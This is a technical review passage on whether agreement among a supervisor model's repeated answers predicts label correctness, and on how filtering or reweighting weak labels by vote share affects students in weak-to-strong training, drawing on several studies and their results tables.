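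A smaller check on three Claude models, with ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions, gave mixed results. Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three, had a vote share of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions. Of those answers, 64% were correct, compared with 58% of all its majority answers. The corresponding figures for the mid-tier Sonnet 4.6 were 80% and 63%. The rank correlation was 0.44 for Opus, 0.74 for Sonnet and 0.29 for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, so agreement did not become steadily less informative as the models improved. Ding could not control the temperature in this check, and the confidence intervals for Opus and Sonnet overlap.

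### Stated confidence and reasoning models

A developer could avoid repeated sampling by asking the supervisor how confident it is. Ding compared vote share with stated confidence on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Vote share had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.21, but the uncertainty was too large to say which was better. A program could read the stated confidence on only 39 of the 50 GPQA questions and on only three of 50 AIME questions.

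Zollo and colleagues made a larger comparison with nine reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The models were small, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so they resemble plausible weak supervisors. The tests covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, with 36 combinations of model and test in all. For each question, the researchers took one answer and measured how many of 100 further samples matched it. The average results were:

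| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.836 | 0.090 |
| Classifier trained on true answers | 0.732 | 0.051 |
| Probability of the response's tokens | 0.655 | 0.197 |
| Stated confidence | 0.635 | 0.268 |

Agreement ranked the answers better than a classifier trained on true answers, although the classifier needed only one response per question. Stated confidence did poorly, even though the researchers tried ten prompts and kept the one that worked best on questions with known answers.

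Agreement was much better calibrated in mathematics (calibration error 0.037) than on factual questions (0.144), probably because calculation mistakes vary more from sample to sample than factual mistakes do.

Zollo and colleagues found little evidence that agreement predicts correctness less well for larger models. Across five Qwen3 models, average accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest to 74% for the largest, while the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.85 to 0.82.

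Stated confidence can be consistent across prompt wordings without accurately predicting correctness. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini about 14,000 factual questions, using four wordings of the instruction to state a confidence. The model was wrong about 62% of the time. The Brier score of its stated confidence stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 under all four wordings. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.38 would have produced a better score of 0.24.

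### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted errors that a model repeats across samples. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They classified the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning and as inconsistent otherwise.

This test requires unanimity, but the low temperature makes unanimity easier to reach. Some of the errors in the self-consistent group would therefore have varied at a higher temperature.

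The researchers tested nine chat models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors but about as many stable errors, or slightly more, so stable errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. A small supervisor therefore makes about as many stable errors as a large one, along with many more scattered errors, which agreement can help to find.

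Tan and colleagues then measured how well semantic entropy separated each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROC was:

| Model | Science, stable | Science, scattered | Trivia, stable | Trivia, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral, 12 billion | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

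The failure on stable errors follows largely from how the researchers formed the groups. Unanimous answers have a semantic entropy of 0, so a correct answer can tie with such an error but can never look more trustworthy. If a share u of the correct answers is also unanimous, the AUROC is

AUROC on stable errors = u/2

This value cannot exceed 0.5. If 90% of the correct answers are unanimous, it is 0.45, close to the typical values in the table. A few measured values are slightly above 0.5, which is possible because the researchers computed the entropy from 10 samples but sorted the errors using 15. The high values for scattered errors also result partly from how that group was defined, since it excludes errors on which all the answers agreed.

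The measurements are still informative, because they show what happens when the mix of errors changes. If s is the share of errors that are stable, then for the same set of correct answers

overall AUROC = s × AUROC on stable errors + (1 − s) × AUROC on scattered errors

If agreement separates correct labels from stable errors with an AUROC of 0.45 and from other errors with an AUROC of 0.90, the overall AUROC is 0.75 when a third of the errors are stable and 0.60 when two thirds are. A supervisor can therefore become more accurate while its agreement becomes less useful for detecting its remaining errors.

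Methods that were not used to define stable errors also worked less well on them than on scattered errors. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on stable errors and 0.67 to 0.85 on scattered ones. A classifier that read the model's internal state, trained on true answers from the same test, reached 0.75 to 0.86 on stable errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on scattered ones. The classifier's partial success means that a model's internal state can contain information about correctness that is missing from its repeated answers.

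### Whether other models repeat the same errors

If stable errors are peculiar to one model, a developer can catch many of them by checking against a second model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. They used this difference to improve their classifier by adding the second model's internal state as it processed the first model's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding Llama 3.1-70B raised the AUROC on stable errors from 0.825 to 0.879, and even a 3-billion-parameter model helped a little.

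Ding's results seem to suggest the opposite. Of 46 GPQA questions, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 both missed 15 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1 did so on 6 of 12. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, Ding shuffled the wrong answers among the questions while preserving each model's preference for particular letters. Chance would have produced matches in 27% to 38% of cases, compared with the observed 50% to 71%. The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus.

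The two studies used different denominators. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's stable errors, including those on questions the other model answered correctly. GPT-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, so the ten errors it shared with Haiku are roughly 40% of its own errors and the six it shared with Opus are about 25%, both still well above 9.6%.

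The kind of question probably explains much of the remaining difference. Two models that are wrong on a four-option question have only three wrong answers to choose from, and both can pick the same tempting one. A trivia question has thousands of possible wrong answers, so a 9.6% overlap is far more than independent errors would produce. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error in every sample, while Ding compared majority answers. Llama 3.1-70B is also much larger than Qwen2.5-14B, so it may have answered many of the questions correctly.

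The two results suggest that a second model is most useful for checking weak labels when the answers are free text. Agreement on a multiple-choice question is weaker evidence that the label is correct, because the models may share a misconception or a bias toward the same option.

### Whether training creates empty agreement

After pretraining, most chat models are post-trained to follow instructions and give responses people prefer. If post-training makes their answers more uniform but no more accurate, their vote shares will overstate their reliability.

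*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with post-trained versions. It reports more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. When base models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, their vote shares were nearly always well calibrated, even for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

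Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by the pretraining objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that follows. Suppose a base model gives its most likely answers a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. The model could reduce its training loss by lowering the probability of its most likely answer whenever that probability is about 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that no adjustment of this kind can reduce the loss if and only if the vote share is calibrated. They assume that pretraining finds such improvements if they are easy to learn.

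A model can easily learn this kind of adjustment only if it can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first word. It plausibly can when asked for the capital of France, but not when it has to do a long calculation. As the theory predicts, base models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. They were underconfident because the majority answer to the easier problems was almost always right, even when its vote share was modest.

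This theory gives a developer a reason to trust agreement that the repeated answers alone cannot provide. Calibration does not remove stable errors, since about 5% of labels with a vote share of 0.95 will still be wrong. Calibration also holds only on average, and only for the kinds of questions the model was trained on.

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The clearest comparison used three versions of the same Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated. Calibration was much worse in a third version, which was also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that teaches a model to favor the better-rated of two responses.

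In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured agreement at different stages of training as the share of TruthfulQA questions on which all the sampled answers fell into one group. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share was 1.0% for the base version and 28.5% for the post-trained one. In a Mistral series, it rose from 0% to 1.5% after fine-tuning on examples and to 4.0% after DPO. In the Tulu 3 series, which is based on Llama, it reached only 0.5%, so the effect depends heavily on the training recipe.

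These figures are indirect evidence. Liu grouped answers by how many pairs of letters they shared, so a chat model's standard phrasing can look like agreement, and a base model's looser phrasing can look like uncertainty. Answer length may also affect the results. In one test, the share for Qwen3 fell from 32% to 8% when the length limit rose from 40 to 200 tokens, but in another it was still 33.5% at 200 tokens. Liu did not report whether accuracy rose with agreement.

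Other results suggest that post-training makes agreement a worse predictor of correctness in some cases but not all. Using twelve answers to a single prompt wording, Cox and colleagues found a higher AUROC for the base version of Llama 2 than for the chat version. But the reasoning models that Zollo and colleagues tested had all gone through post-training, and their agreement was well calibrated in mathematics. Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini cannot isolate the effect of post-training, because the two models differ in size as well as in training.

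The supervisors in the main weak-to-strong experiments were pretrained models fine-tuned on true answers. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory covers this kind of training, so these supervisors' vote shares should be fairly well calibrated on similar questions. The vote shares of a chat model used as a supervisor are less likely to be well calibrated, and having the base version judge the chat version's answers does not always solve this. Zollo and colleagues scored the final answers of Qwen3 reasoning models by the probabilities that the base versions gave them, and the average AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

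### Long answers

In a long text, one false claim can lead to others. If a model writes that a scientist grew up in Vienna when she grew up in Prague, it may go on to name a school in Vienna. Continuations sampled after the first mistake may then all agree on the wrong city.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Qwen3 models write long factual answers and used a Claude model with web search to check each claim. False claims became rarer with model size, but a false claim became a stronger sign that the next one would also be false. In the smallest model, the next claim was false 74% of the time after a true claim and about 80% of the time after a false one, a ratio of 1.08. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 29% and about 50%, a ratio of 1.71.

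Semantic entropy was higher for the first false claim in a run than for later ones. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.255 nats for first claims and 0.167 for later ones. Across four models, it was 28% to 34% lower for later claims, which were also more numerous (10,900 compared with 2,858). A filter with a fixed entropy threshold would therefore catch the first false claim in a run more readily than later ones.

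The comparison includes only false claims, so Chakrabarti did not test whether true claims have even lower entropy. If they do, the score could still rank the later errors correctly. A developer who needs to score a long label could ask about each claim in a new prompt that omits the earlier text, so that the first mistake does not influence the answers.

### Model judges and people

Many weak labels are preferences between two responses, which rarely have a provably correct answer, so researchers compare a model's judgments with people's. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 judged pairs of deliberately similar responses in both orders and gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. In a separate comparison that excluded ties and verdicts that changed with the order, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while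 the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

As with multiple-choice options, a preference for longer answers can persist when their order changes. In the same study, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model usually preferred an answer that the researchers had padded with rephrased versions of its list items. People may share this preference, so human judgments are also an imperfect standard.

When the supervisor is a person, memory makes a second answer less informative. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The gain was about a tenth of what another person's guess would have added when the second guess was immediate,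 and about a third after three weeks.

Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) confirmed this pattern with 1.2 million guesses from three competitions, in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. Even averaging many guesses from one person was barely better than averaging two guesses from different people. Most of a person's error therefore stays the same from one guess to the next, as it does with a model that has a stable bias.

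These experiments measured the benefit of averaging, but Koriat (2011) studied consistency itself in *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*. People repeatedly judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. They were more confident in the choices they made more consistently. On items that most people got wrong, they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A developer who asks a reviewer the same question twice should therefore wait before asking again, and would usually learn more by asking someone else.

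### Where the signal was strong or weak

Agreement predicted correctness better when a question had many possible answers. In Ding's audit, every model had a higher rank correlation on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, than on GPQA, which has four options, even though the models were right less often on AIME.

The subject also mattered. For the five Qwen3 models that Zollo and colleagues tested, the average AUROC of agreement on each test was:

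| Test | Accuracy of the models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PolyMath (mathematics in eight languages) | 64–92% | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 22–70% | 0.89 |
| SciQ (science) | 41–69% | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 81–95% | 0.80 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 21–46% | 0.72 |

Agreement separated correct from incorrect answers better on TriviaQA than on GSM8K, even though the models were often wrong on TriviaQA and rarely wrong on GSM8K. Their wrong answers on TriviaQA varied enough that low agreement identified many of them.

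The weakest result came from TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions. On 200 of its questions, Liu found an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.51 for semantic entropy, regardless of which of three models compared the answers.

Across these studies, agreement was most useful when questions had many possible short answers and either a base model answered directly or a small reasoning model solved math problems. It was least useful for misconceptions and for difficult four-option questions answered by a chat model that nearly always gave the same answer when asked again.

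## Filtering and reweighting weak labels by agreement

Developers can use agreement scores in training by discarding labels with low scores (filtering) or by giving labels with high scores more influence on the student (reweighting). If agreement predicts correctness, both methods make the training signal more accurate. The student doesn't necessarily improve, because filtering also leaves the student with fewer questions and changes how difficult they are overall.

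### The first direct test

Guo and Yang tested both methods in 2024, with open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters as supervisors and students. They used four datasets: MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a sentence) and part of ETHICS (judging whether someone's behavior in a story is acceptable).

For multiple-choice questions, a program put the options in several orders. For GSM8K, GPT-4o rewrote each problem several times. The supervisor answered every version once, and p(a) is the share of votes for answer a.

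The researchers filtered the questions by computing the entropy of these shares and keeping the half with the lowest entropy. They put all the answers to those questions into the training set, each with its own version of the prompt, so some minority answers remained.

Reweighting keeps every question but multiplies the training loss for each answer by a weight:

w(a) = exp(p(a)/T) / Σ exp(p(b)/T)

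The sum runs over the different answers b to the question. The constant T, which Guo and Yang set to 0.2, controls how strongly the weights favor common answers and is unrelated to the sampling temperature. For a question with N versions, the total loss is

L = (1/N) Σ w(aᵢ) × loss(xᵢ, aᵢ)

Here xᵢ is version i of the question and aᵢ is the supervisor's answer to it. With five versions, the weights are:

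| Votes | Weight of each answer | Average weight of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 3, 2 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 each | 0.20 |

The method therefore favors common answers within a question and also gives more influence to questions on which the supervisor agrees with itself.

On all four datasets, labels with lower entropy were correct more often. The effect on the students was less regular. On MMLU, the PGR was:

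| Supervisor and student | Plain weak labels | Filtered, same size | Filtered, all prompts | Reweighted, same size | Reweighted, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

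"Same size" means the researchers randomly sampled the new training data so that the student saw as many examples as it did with plain weak labels.

Filtering with all prompts raised the student's accuracy in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and models, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one. Reweighting with all prompts raised it in 14 and lowered it slightly in two.

### The missing comparison

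Guo and Yang never trained a student on all the prompt versions without a filter or weights. Their results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing reliable labels and how much from giving the student more varied prompts.

The same-size results suggest that the amount of data mattered a great deal. With Llama2-13B as the student, filtering raised the PGR on MMLU from 0.39 to 0.91 with all the prompts, but only to 0.40 with the original number of examples. Outside ETHICS, filtering raised accuracy by a median of 1.5 percentage points with all the prompts and 0.5 points with the original number of examples.

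On ETHICS, filtering helped much more, even at the same size. The Llama2-7B supervisor was right 79% of the time. Its three students reached only 67%, 73% and 61% when trained on plain weak labels, but 81%, 82% and 80% after same-size filtering.

This result could be the clearest evidence for filtering, but the new prompts may explain part of it. A student that always sees the options in the same order can learn the supervisor's preference for a position, and reordering the options weakens that pattern even without filtering. Training a student on the reordered prompts with every label kept would show whether this happened, but that comparison is missing.

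The GSM8K results are weak evidence for or against filtering, because the scores were so low. The models were prompted to give the number before the explanation, and Llama2-7B solved only 5.8% of the problems. Same-size filtering raised the PGR of Llama2-13B from 0.24 to 0.43, a difference of about four problems out of 1,319.

### Vote-share thresholds for reasoning

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test on mathematics because it uses stronger models and written-out reasoning. Chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters supervised base models with 67 or 70 billion. For each problem, the supervisor wrote ten solutions at temperature 0.6. The researchers used the majority answer as the label and kept it only if its vote share reached a threshold.

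They then tried to recover the discarded problems. The student trained on the filtered labels generated new solutions to them, and the same kind of filter removed the uncertain ones. They trained a fresh copy of the large model on the remaining solutions and the original filtered labels.

The following table gives the percentage of test problems solved on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems:

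| Training labels | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the supervisor itself) | 74.8 | 23.8 | 48.4 | 11.4 |
| Unfiltered weak labels | 75.2 | 27.2 | 62.4 | 16.8 |
| Vote share of at least 0.3 | 79.4 | 27.2 | 68.7 | 21.2 |
| At least 0.5 | 79.0 | 30.0 | 69.7 | 17.6 |
| At least 0.7 | 80.3 | 34.4 | 71.1 | 16.4 |
| At least 0.9 | 80.1 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 12.0 |
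| Unanimous | 78.2 | 22.6 | 67.6 | not reported |
| Best result with relabeled problems | 81.5 | 35.2 | 72.9 | 21.8 |
| True labels | 80.4 | 33.2 | 75.7 | 19.6 |

With Llama 3 on GSM8K, the PGR rose from 0.07 without a filter to 0.99 with a filter threshold of 0.7, and to 1.21 with the relabeled problems.

Majority voting may have produced this gain mainly by choosing better answers rather than by discarding labels. The PGR had already reached 0.82 at a threshold of 0.3, which removes only problems on which no answer got three of the ten votes. On MATH, however, removing uncertain labels probably did matter, because the Llama student gained nothing at a threshold of 0.3 and seven percentage points at 0.7.

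Relabeling improved accuracy only with a second filter. At a first-stage threshold of 0.6, the Llama student solved 80.1% of the GSM8K problems. Adding the relabeled problems raised this to 81.5% with the second filter but lowered it to 78.8% without one.

The benefit was smaller on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, where Shi and colleagues filtered by the supervisor's probabilities instead of repeated answers. Filtering raised the PGR of a 14-billion-parameter student from 0.50 to 0.58, and it reached 0.61 after relabeling.

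### Why PGR can exceed 1

A PGR above 1 means the student outperformed the same model trained on true labels. This is possible because the strong ceiling comes from one training run, and different training data may produce a better model even if some labels are wrong.

One reason is the choice of questions. In a chess experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a student on puzzles chosen by their learned filter, using the weak supervisor's moves as labels. The student solved 44.1% of the test puzzles, compared with 39.9% for a student trained on the same number of puzzles with true labels. Training on the selected puzzles with true labels gave 43.6%, so almost all the advantage came from which puzzles the student saw.

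In the mathematics experiments, the student learned from complete solutions written by a chat model. The form of these solutions may also have helped, by making them better training material than the solutions in the original dataset.

Chance and selection also inflate the figures. With Llama 3 on GSM8K, only 5.6 percentage points separated the supervisor from the ceiling, so a PGR of 1.21 means about 15 more correct answers than the ceiling model gave, which is roughly the sampling error of either score. The best results also come from thresholds chosen by their scores on the test problems. For DeepSeek on MATH, the best PGR was 1.27 on 500 problems, but the same model reached only 1.07 on a set of 5,000.

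### The loss of hard questions

Stricter thresholds made the labels more accurate, but beyond some point the students got worse. When Llama 3 learned only from MATH problems on which all ten answers agreed, it solved 22.6% of the test problems, fewer than its supervisor did.

A supervisor's repeated answers tend to agree on easy problems, so the filter removes hard ones. On MATH, where difficulty ranges from 1 to 5, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as the threshold rose. The mix of topics also changed, with the share of problems on counting and probability falling from 10.8% to 4.3%.

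A stricter threshold leaves fewer problems as well as easier ones, and the smaller number may also contribute to the decline. Shi and colleagues did not hold the number of problems constant.

The chess experiments come closer to isolating the effect of difficulty. The learned filter favored easy puzzles, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew a random set with the same distribution of difficulty and about the same label accuracy as an ordinary random sample. Students of different sizes then solved these shares of the test puzzles:

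| Student | Random puzzles | Random, but easier | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| 8 billion | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% |
| 14 billion | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% |

Easier puzzles helped the two smaller students and hurt the two larger ones. Losing hard questions may therefore matter most when the student is much stronger than its supervisor, the case weak-to-strong research is meant to address. The larger students still benefited from the filter overall, so its other effects outweighed the loss.

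### Correcting labels and extending beyond them

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) distinguishes two ways a student can outperform its supervisor. The student can correct wrong labels among its training examples (pseudolabel correction), and it can correctly answer examples the supervisor left unlabeled because it was unsure (coverage expansion).

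Their main example is a crude rule for classifying film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. The student is a simple classifier that uses a pretrained language model's numerical representation of the text.

On negative reviews that had a label, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% in five training runs. On positive reviews that had a label, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%, so the student did not correct the rule's errors. On reviews without a label, the student was wrong at most 16% of the time for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing.

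The theory explains this through neighbors, which are examples that mean nearly the same thing, such as paraphrases. Suppose a review has the wrong label but many of its neighbors have the right one. A student that treats neighbors alike can't reproduce the wrong label without also making mistakes on those neighbors, so fitting their correct labels pushes it to predict the right label for the review too.

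If the student always treats neighbors alike, one of the paper's theorems reduces to

student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the share of wrong labels, which must be below one half, and d is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels. c measures how well the correctly labeled examples connect to the wrongly labeled ones. Roughly, if a large group contains a share u of the correctly labeled examples, at least a share c × u of the wrongly labeled ones must be neighbors of that group.

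For example, suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 18% of them. With c = 0.8, the student's error is at most 0.18 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2), or 14%, which is lower than the labels' 20%. As c approaches 0, the bound rises to 38% and no longer guarantees any correction.

A similar condition applies to examples without labels. The student can be accurate on them if they have enough neighbors among the labeled examples.

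Filtering by agreement lowers α, which makes correction easier, but it also moves questions from the labeled group to the unlabeled one. A low threshold removes some questions but leaves their neighbors labeled, so the student can still learn to answer the removed ones. A high threshold may remove nearly all the hard problems of a certain kind, and the remaining easy ones may be too different for the student to learn the hard ones from them.

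Shi and colleagues use this theory to explain why performance first rises and then falls as the threshold increases. Relabeling puts some hard problems back into the labeled group. But the theorems give only upper bounds on the error, and nobody measured c for the mathematics problems, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold varied widely. In the first stage of the mathematics experiments, it was 0.7 for three of the four combinations but 0.3 for DeepSeek on MATH. In that case, a threshold of 0.7 produced a student slightly worse than one trained on unfiltered labels. The DeepSeek supervisor solved only 11% of the test problems, so few of its answers could reach a high vote share.

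A developer who can check some labels by hand can at least control their accuracy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe a method that works with any score, including vote share. Suppose the developer fixes a threshold, checks n randomly chosen labels above it and finds that a share r of them is wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of wrong labels above the threshold is no more than

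r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

If 5% of the checked labels are wrong, the developer needs to have checked about 460 labels to conclude with 90% confidence that the true error rate is at most 10%.

In the chess experiment, the researchers used this rule with 3,000 checked puzzles and a 10% limit on wrong labels. It kept 16% of the remaining labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. Comparing many thresholds weakens the guarantee, because one can pass by luck. When the researchers corrected for this, no threshold met the limit.

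Such a check doesn't identify the threshold that produces the best student. For DeepSeek on MATH, the best student learned from the least strictly filtered labels.

### Stable errors that pass the filter

Filtering by agreement changes both the number and the kind of errors in the training data. Even a filter that requires every answer to match keeps the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted, though it removes most scattered errors.

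Suppose 800 of 1,000 labels are right, 150 have scattered errors, and 50 have stable errors that follow a common pattern. An agreement filter keeps 500 labels, of which 455 are right and 45 have stable errors. The share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 9%, but the share with stable errors rises from 5% to 9%.

If the student would have averaged out the scattered errors anyway, removing them brings little benefit, and the filter makes the remaining pattern of errors more prominent. As in the earlier constructed example, the result depends on how consistent the supervisor is when it is right.

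Lang and colleagues' theory gives a reason why patterned errors are harder to correct. If a supervisor uses the wrong formula for every problem of a certain type, the neighbors of each mislabeled problem are mislabeled too. The student can then reproduce the whole pattern without contradicting any correct label. In the bound, c is close to 0 for these problems.

Burns and colleagues used simulated supervisors to compare random and patterned errors directly, and found that students could correct randomly flipped labels but hardly any of the mistakes that were easy for the students to represent.

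*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found a similar result with arithmetic. Small models learned to add numbers of up to 10 digits, then trained in eight rounds on their own answers to problems with 11 to 18 digits. When the researchers next trained them on 19-digit problems with some labels replaced at random, performance remained strong even with up to 80% of the labels random. Models trained on their own answers did worse than models trained on randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy, with the same number of examples and training steps. The models' own mistakes followed a pattern, with the first wrong digit usually near the most significant end of the number.

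*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models from scratch on equal amounts of correct and incorrect material to test the effect of a consistent false rule. When all the wrong answers followed one rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model preferred the correct answer to the false one in 47% of pairs. When the wrong answers followed two different rules, the figure rose to 79%.

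The false answers together received about as much probability as before, so the model had not become more truthful overall. The two false rules divided that probability between them, much as scattered errors divide the votes in self-consistency. Larger models, with up to 86 million parameters, also showed no preference for the truth over a single consistent false rule.

These experiments support the idea that patterned errors do more damage than random ones at the same accuracy. They don't show how often this happens after filtering by agreement. Testing that would require training the same strong student on two sets of filtered labels with equal accuracy, one with the supervisor's stable errors and one with random errors. The models trained from scratch also lacked a strong student's pretrained knowledge, which could help it reject a false rule.

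One possible remedy is to select data by the student's confidence instead of the supervisor's. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors that rely on misleading features of the data, such as those tied to demographic groups. It proposes training the student on the weak labels, then retraining it on the examples it is most confident about. This could correct the supervisor's bias if the student has not learned it, but a student that has learned it may be confident in the biased labels too.

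### Agreement among different labelers

Different labelers may not consistently make the same errors, so agreement between them can be stronger evidence that a label is correct than repeated answers from one labeler. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to biological reasoning, such as predicting how switching off one gene affects another, by training a model to judge whether each step in a chain of reasoning is correct.

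Six automatic labelers rated every step. Three used the same large model as a judge but gave it different background information. The other three used smaller models to continue the reasoning from that step and checked how often they reached the right final answer. The majority rating became the label.

The method scores each label in two ways. Self-consensus measures how much the labelers agree on one step, and equals 1 minus the variance of their ratings. Neighborhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps. Splitting each score into high and low gives four groups.

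The researchers tested the trained model by having it choose the best of eight chains of reasoning about a type of cell that was absent from its training data. They measured the result by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true positives found:

- With all 351,000 training examples, the F1 score was about 62% with labels from one labeler and 64% with majority labels from all six.
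- With 100,000 examples chosen to balance the four groups, it was about 64.5%.
- With only the steps that scored high on both measures, about 62% of all the step labels, it was close to 64%.

Adding steps on which the labelers disagreed but whose neighbors had high agreement improved the result further, although training on these steps alone produced much weaker models. This fits Lang and colleagues' account, in which a student can learn about uncertain examples from reliable neighbors. The improvement also suggests that discarding every disputed label loses useful data.

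The labelers used the true final answer to each question, which ordinary weak supervisors don't have. Neighborhood consensus also measures only whether the labelers agree on nearby steps, so if all six share a misconception about a biological mechanism, every step that relies on it can score high on both measures.

Li and Cai show that agreement can't determine how much weight to give each of several supervisors. They construct two situations with two supervisors, each of which gives exactly the same answers and produces exactly the same student in both. The student trained on the first supervisor has a higher squared error than that supervisor in one situation and a lower one in the other. The best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one situation and 3/8 in the other.

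A few checked labels can resolve this. For the linear students that Li and Cai study, the choice between two supervisors depends on only one unknown quantity, however complex the student's internal features are.

### Predicting correctness from internal activations

Uzunoğlu and colleagues filter labels without using agreement. Their learned filter is a small neural network that uses the supervisor's activations (the numbers the model computes internally) at the last token of its answer to predict whether the answer is right. Training the filter requires questions with known answers, but applying it requires only one answer per question.

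The team compared this filter with agreement between two different weak supervisors. All methods selected the same number of labels, so unlike in Guo and Yang's main results, differences in the amount of data can't explain the outcome. The students' average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests was:

| Student | Random weak labels | Two supervisors agree | Learned filter | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
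| OLMo2, 7 billion parameters | 69.3% | 70.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 74.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 83.8% | 82.9% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Selecting labels that two supervisors agreed on helped the OLMo2 students but left these Qwen3 students slightly worse than random selection did. The learned filter helped all of them.

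The main comparisons don't include repeated sampling of one supervisor, so they don't show whether the learned filter is better than vote share. Two single answers also can only agree or disagree, whereas ten samples can distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous vote.

The learned filter may have an advantage on stable errors, since the classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on internal states could detect some mistakes that the model repeated every time. But its performance depends on the format of the questions. A filter trained on one multiple-choice test averaged an AUROC of 0.92 on others, while one trained on chess puzzles reached only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. Learned filters also can't be used with a human supervisor or a commercial model that hides its activations, whereas repeated questioning works with both.

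## Training a model on its own majority answers

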